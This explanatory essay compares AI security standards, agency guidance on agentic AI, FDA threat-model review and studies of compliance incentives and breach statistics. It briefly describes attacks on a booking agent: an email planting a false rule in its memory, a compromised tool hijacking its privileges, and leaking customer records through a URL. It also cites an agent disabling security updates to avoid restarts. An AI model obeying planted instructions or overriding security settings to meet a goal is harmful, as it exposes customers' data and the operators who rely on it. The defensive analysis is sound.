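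The standards body ETSI adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. The standard covers an AI system's whole life, from design to disposal. It assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt a system, and to system operators, who deploy and maintain it. The booking platform's developer has both roles. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

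These are its main provisions on threats and risk:

| Provision | Who has to act | What they do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers and system operators | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Shall |
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers and system operators | Review the threat modelling regularly and cover attacks specific to AI | Should |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Nobody named | Address the risks that arise when somebody adds or updates a setting or configuration option, at any stage | Shall |
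| 5.1.3-1.2 | Developers | Manage the risk from functions of a model that the system doesn't need | Shall |
| 5.1.3-1.3 | System operators | Apply controls, taking account of cost and their own risk tolerance | Shall |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers, then system operators | Pass on threats that the developer can't resolve, first to operators and then to end-users | Shall |
| 5.1.3-4 | Developers and system operators | Monitor and review the infrastructure continuously | Should |

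The rule about settings is stricter than an annual review, because giving the booking agent's read-only database account full access would call for a new analysis. The settings rule may not cover the failed-payments attack, in which a customer's email plants a false rule in the agent's memory, because nobody changes a setting. Regular reviews might catch the attack, but they are only recommended, with no stated interval.

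The standard's examples of attacks are data poisoning, model inversion (working out training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). These also fit the booking agent poorly, because its developer doesn't train a model. Indirect prompt injection appears in the introduction but not among these examples, although the general duty to analyse threats still covers it.

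Another provision of EN 304 223 is more useful for agents. It requires developers and system operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs, and to assess the risk of those permissions. An auditor using the standard could reasonably ask why an agent that answers support emails has full access to the production database.

No company has to follow the standard unless a contract or another rule requires it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but adoption makes it a national standard, not a law. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation. In January, Wired-Gov reported that a companion specification for assessing conformity was still in development. Until auditors share a method, one might accept a threat model that another would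 reject.

### Advice from six cyber agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026, deals with agents directly. Its co-authors are two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They sort the risks into five categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
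|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A calendar bot can read everybody's meetings, not just those of the person asking |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A support agent relies on an old permission check after an attacker has taken over one of its components |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
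| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread a failure | Agents accept another agent's invented answer as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out why something happened | Several agents each make part of a payment decision, and the logs don't show which one caused the error |

The guidance illustrates privilege risks with an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. For convenience, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers no alert, and the logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's identity.

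This is another confused deputy, like the booking agent, but here the attacker gets in through a tool instead of an email. The organisation considered the tool low-risk, an easy mistake for anyone who rates components separately. An analyst who followed the tool's output to the payment system would rate the tool by what the agent can do. The danger also grew after deployment, as other agents began to rely on this one. That didn't require anyone to change a setting, so ETSI's rule about settings might not have prompted a new analysis.

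The agencies recommend "realistic threat modelling" when an organisation plans to deploy an agent, using current threat lists such as those from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. They advise that testers should base their scenarios on the threat model, and that operators should keep assessing the agent as threats change. For risks that come from interactions between components, they recommend STPA. They warn that existing lists may miss attacks unique to agents, though this is less true now that OWASP and MITRE both cover agents.

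All of this is guidance that an organisation can ignore without breaking a rule. The publishers describe the document as general material that should not be treated as legal advice, and they accept no liability for losses. The booking developer already ignores the most demanding part, which is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data.

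### How the FDA reviews threat models

Binding US law on medical devices brings threat models before a regulator. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Before selling such a device, the manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of its software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities that appear later. The manufacturer must also have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of security, and failing to have them is a prohibited act.

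FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model as part of their evidence. The law doesn't mention threat modelling by name, and FDA allows a different approach if it satisfies the law. In practice, the recommendation has a strong influence. *There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes threat modelling as something regulators now require for medical devices, although no regulator prescribes a method.

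The FDA asks for several things that would help any outside reviewer:

- **Assumptions.** The manufacturer states what it takes for granted about the device's surroundings. The FDA's own example is to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay messages.
- **Diagrams with explanations.** These show the whole system, how updates reach the device, how an attack could harm many patients at once, and how the device is secured in particular uses.
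- **Links between documents.** A reviewer can follow each threat to its risk rating and to the tests. If an attacker could send a false dose to an insulin pump, the reviewer should be able to find the safeguard and the evidence that it works.
- **Known vulnerabilities.** The manufacturer explains how it found each one, which helps the FDA judge whether it searched thoroughly.

The FDA expects more documentation for a networked device than for a simple, unconnected thermometer. It also recommends rating how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, because past incidents can't give a reliable probability of an attack. Manufacturers should update the threat model when they learn of new threats, including after the device is on sale.

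An FDA reviewer therefore sees much more than an auditor who checks only that a company has a threat modelling policy. But the reviewer still depends on what the manufacturer chose to analyse. Thompson and colleagues watched 12 medical device security experts look for threats in invented devices. The experts moved between threats, mitigations, safety concerns and ways of using the device rather than working through a list in order, and they often relied on personal experience. A neat submission may therefore give little idea of how the team searched. The study can't show how good real submissions are, because experts were unwilling to discuss their own products' threat models.

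### When a threat model becomes audit evidence

The most obvious benefit of requiring threat modelling is that it gets done. In interviews for *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), 17 practitioners said they used threat modelling to decide which security features a system needs, and 8 did not. Most used a lightweight approach. The five who mentioned formal, model-based techniques worked in regulated fields such as cars and medical devices. Practitioners whose customers didn't take security seriously were less likely to do threat modelling.

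This suggests that outside pressure makes a difference, but it is weak evidence for the effect of regulation. Failures in cars and medical devices can kill people, so their manufacturers might use more formal methods even without regulation.

An audit could also make teams act on what they find. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security practitioners at seven large organisations for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. Most of these organisations encouraged threat modelling without requiring it, and usually left each team to follow up its own findings. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, tended to find problems that the teams had never fixed. An auditor who asked what had happened to each finding might have caught some of these problems earlier.

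The same practitioners feared that a requirement would turn threat modelling into a box-ticking exercise. One member of security staff predicted that developers "will just not write stuff down anymore". Verreydt and colleagues didn't compare teams with and without a requirement, so their study doesn't show whether this would happen.

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) reports more direct testimony from an expert who had helped to write US security standards for the power grid. The regulator can fine a company up to $1 million a day, even for problems that the company reports itself. A company that does more than the standard requires may find more problems and be fined for them. The expert thought this discouraged companies from sharing information, and proposed ending fines for self-reported problems.

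The expert also said that most grid operators were unwilling to collect their logs on a separate machine, partly because an attacker could exploit it and partly because it gave auditors one more thing to penalise. Stevens and colleagues found a similar incentive in the payment card industry's standard. Two of its sections add audit checks only if a company has a particular safeguard, so leaving out the safeguard avoids the checks. The researchers rated this a low risk because neither safeguard mattered much.

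These examples concern logs and safeguards, but a threat model creates the same temptation. Suppose the booking company knows that its agent could leak customer records through the browser. It could record this in either of two ways:

| Written for the engineers | Written for the auditor |
|---|---|
| The agent can put customer records in a web address and open it. We have no mitigation yet. The head of support accepted the risk until March. | Data leakage: mitigated by sandbox. |

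The second version is less likely to attract questions, even though the browser runs outside the sandbox. It is also useless to a tester.

Rules can reduce this temptation by making it less damaging to disclose threats. ETSI requires developers to communicate threats they can't resolve, so the record is expected to include unresolved threats. When the FDA asks how a manufacturer found its known vulnerabilities, a short list from a careless search may look worse than a long list from a careful one.

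*Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) goes further and argues that companies should usually make their threat models public so that customers and security researchers can challenge them. It notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to document risk assessments, and argues that most threat models describe a design without revealing much that would help an attacker. The booking platform's attack trees are less safe to publish because they show which exits are open. The company could publish a version without the open exits, but customers would miss the part that affects them most. *Publish Your Threat Models!* accepts that disclosure makes sense only when the benefits exceed the effort and risk.

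### Security problems in compliance standards

A company that records everything honestly may still be following a flawed standard. In the same study, Stevens and colleagues examined three US standards, for federal tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid. At least three researchers read each standard line by line, looking for anything that would leave an organisation insecure even if it complied fully. They then asked four compliance experts to judge a sample of the problems they found.

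| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

"Confirmed" means that an expert had seen the problem in practice, and "plausible" means that it could happen in another organisation. The researchers rated 28 of the 148 problems as high or extremely high risk.

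Some rules made security worse. The tax standard required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the passwords down. Other rules left gaps, such as one in the same standard that let technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker had already infected it. An agent's memory could have this problem too. If the booking company restored the memory from Tuesday's backup, it would bring back the false rule that a customer planted on Monday.

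The payment card standard protected only the part of a network that held card data, so an attacker could get in through a poorly protected system next to it. The next version of the standard changed this. Stevens and colleagues tried nine times over three months to report their findings to the tax authority and received only automated replies.

The 36 confirmed problems don't mean that three-quarters of all 148 are real, because the researchers deliberately sent the experts more of the serious ones. The tax and payment card standards accounted for 35 of the 36. The electricity expert confirmed only one, partly because the researchers had read a single electricity document, and others in the same family filled some of the gaps. On the other hand, the experts worked in compliance and may have been inclined to defend the standards. They also sometimes rejected a problem because their own organisation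 had a safeguard that the standard didn't require.

All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as checklists, so it is reasonable to treat them that way, though it may seem unfair to the people who wrote them. The compliance team at New York City Cyber Command, the agency where Stevens had earlier studied threat modelling, spent about four months preparing for a visit from auditors.

The study shows that an organisation can comply fully and still be insecure, but not that it would be safer without the standard. One payment card assessor told the researchers that companies often put off fixing known flaws, then assign one or two people to fix them full-time in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. The flaws stayed open too long, but companies did fix them because of the inspection.

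### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

Individual breaches can't show whether compliance improves security. Auditors certified the retailer Target under the payment card standard in September 2013, and it had a massive data breach that November. The certification may have been useless, or Target might have had an earlier or worse breach without it.

Comparing many companies is better, but companies that get certified differ from those that don't. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, and a certificate has no effect at all on security. Half have a well-funded security team and a 4 percent chance of a breach each year. The other half have a 12 percent chance. The well-funded companies find it easier to get certified, so 400 of them have a certificate, compared with 100 of the others. The expected breach rates are:

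Certified: (400 × 4% + 100 × 12%) ÷ 500 = 5.6%

Not certified: (100 × 4% + 400 × 12%) ÷ 500 = 10.4%

The certificate does nothing, but a selection effect makes it seem to cut breaches almost in half. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing companies with similar budgets, although they may not be able to measure everything that matters, such as how seriously managers take security.

Other differences can hide a real benefit. Companies with valuable data may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to attract attackers. Certified companies may also notice more of their breaches, since many standards require logs. If the certified companies in the example detect 90 percent of their breaches and the others detect only 50 percent, the recorded rates are 5.0 and 5.2 percent, and nobody could tell from the records how large the real difference was.

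A researcher could compare companies that are alike except for the rules they have to follow. The electricity standards, for example, impose fewer controls on smaller power producers, so the researcher could compare producers just above and just below a size threshold. But the expert who spoke to Stevens and colleagues worried that attackers would target the producers with fewer controls. A lower breach rate above the threshold might then mean that the rules had diverted attacks to smaller producers without reducing the total.

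Research on threat modelling itself has a similar difficulty. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 14 student teams built a secure hub for connected devices. The teams with more thorough designs and threat models wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. Threat modelling may have helped, but the more thorough teams may also have had better programmers.

Stevens and colleagues didn't measure breach rates, and their study predates today's AI agents. Neither Verreydt and colleagues nor Thompson and colleagues studied agents. These studies' findings about incentives probably apply to agents too, because people have the same reasons to please an auditor whatever the technology. The findings are much weaker evidence about whether a particular control would protect an agent.

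A before-and-after comparison would also be harder to interpret for agents. If the booking company earned a certificate in the same month it switched to a newer Claude model, the number of successful prompt injections might fall because of the model alone. The company could avoid this by keeping the model fixed and running the tests from its attack trees before and after the compliance work. It would also need to repeat the tests some months later, since Stevens and colleagues report that many organisations neglect security maintenance between audits.
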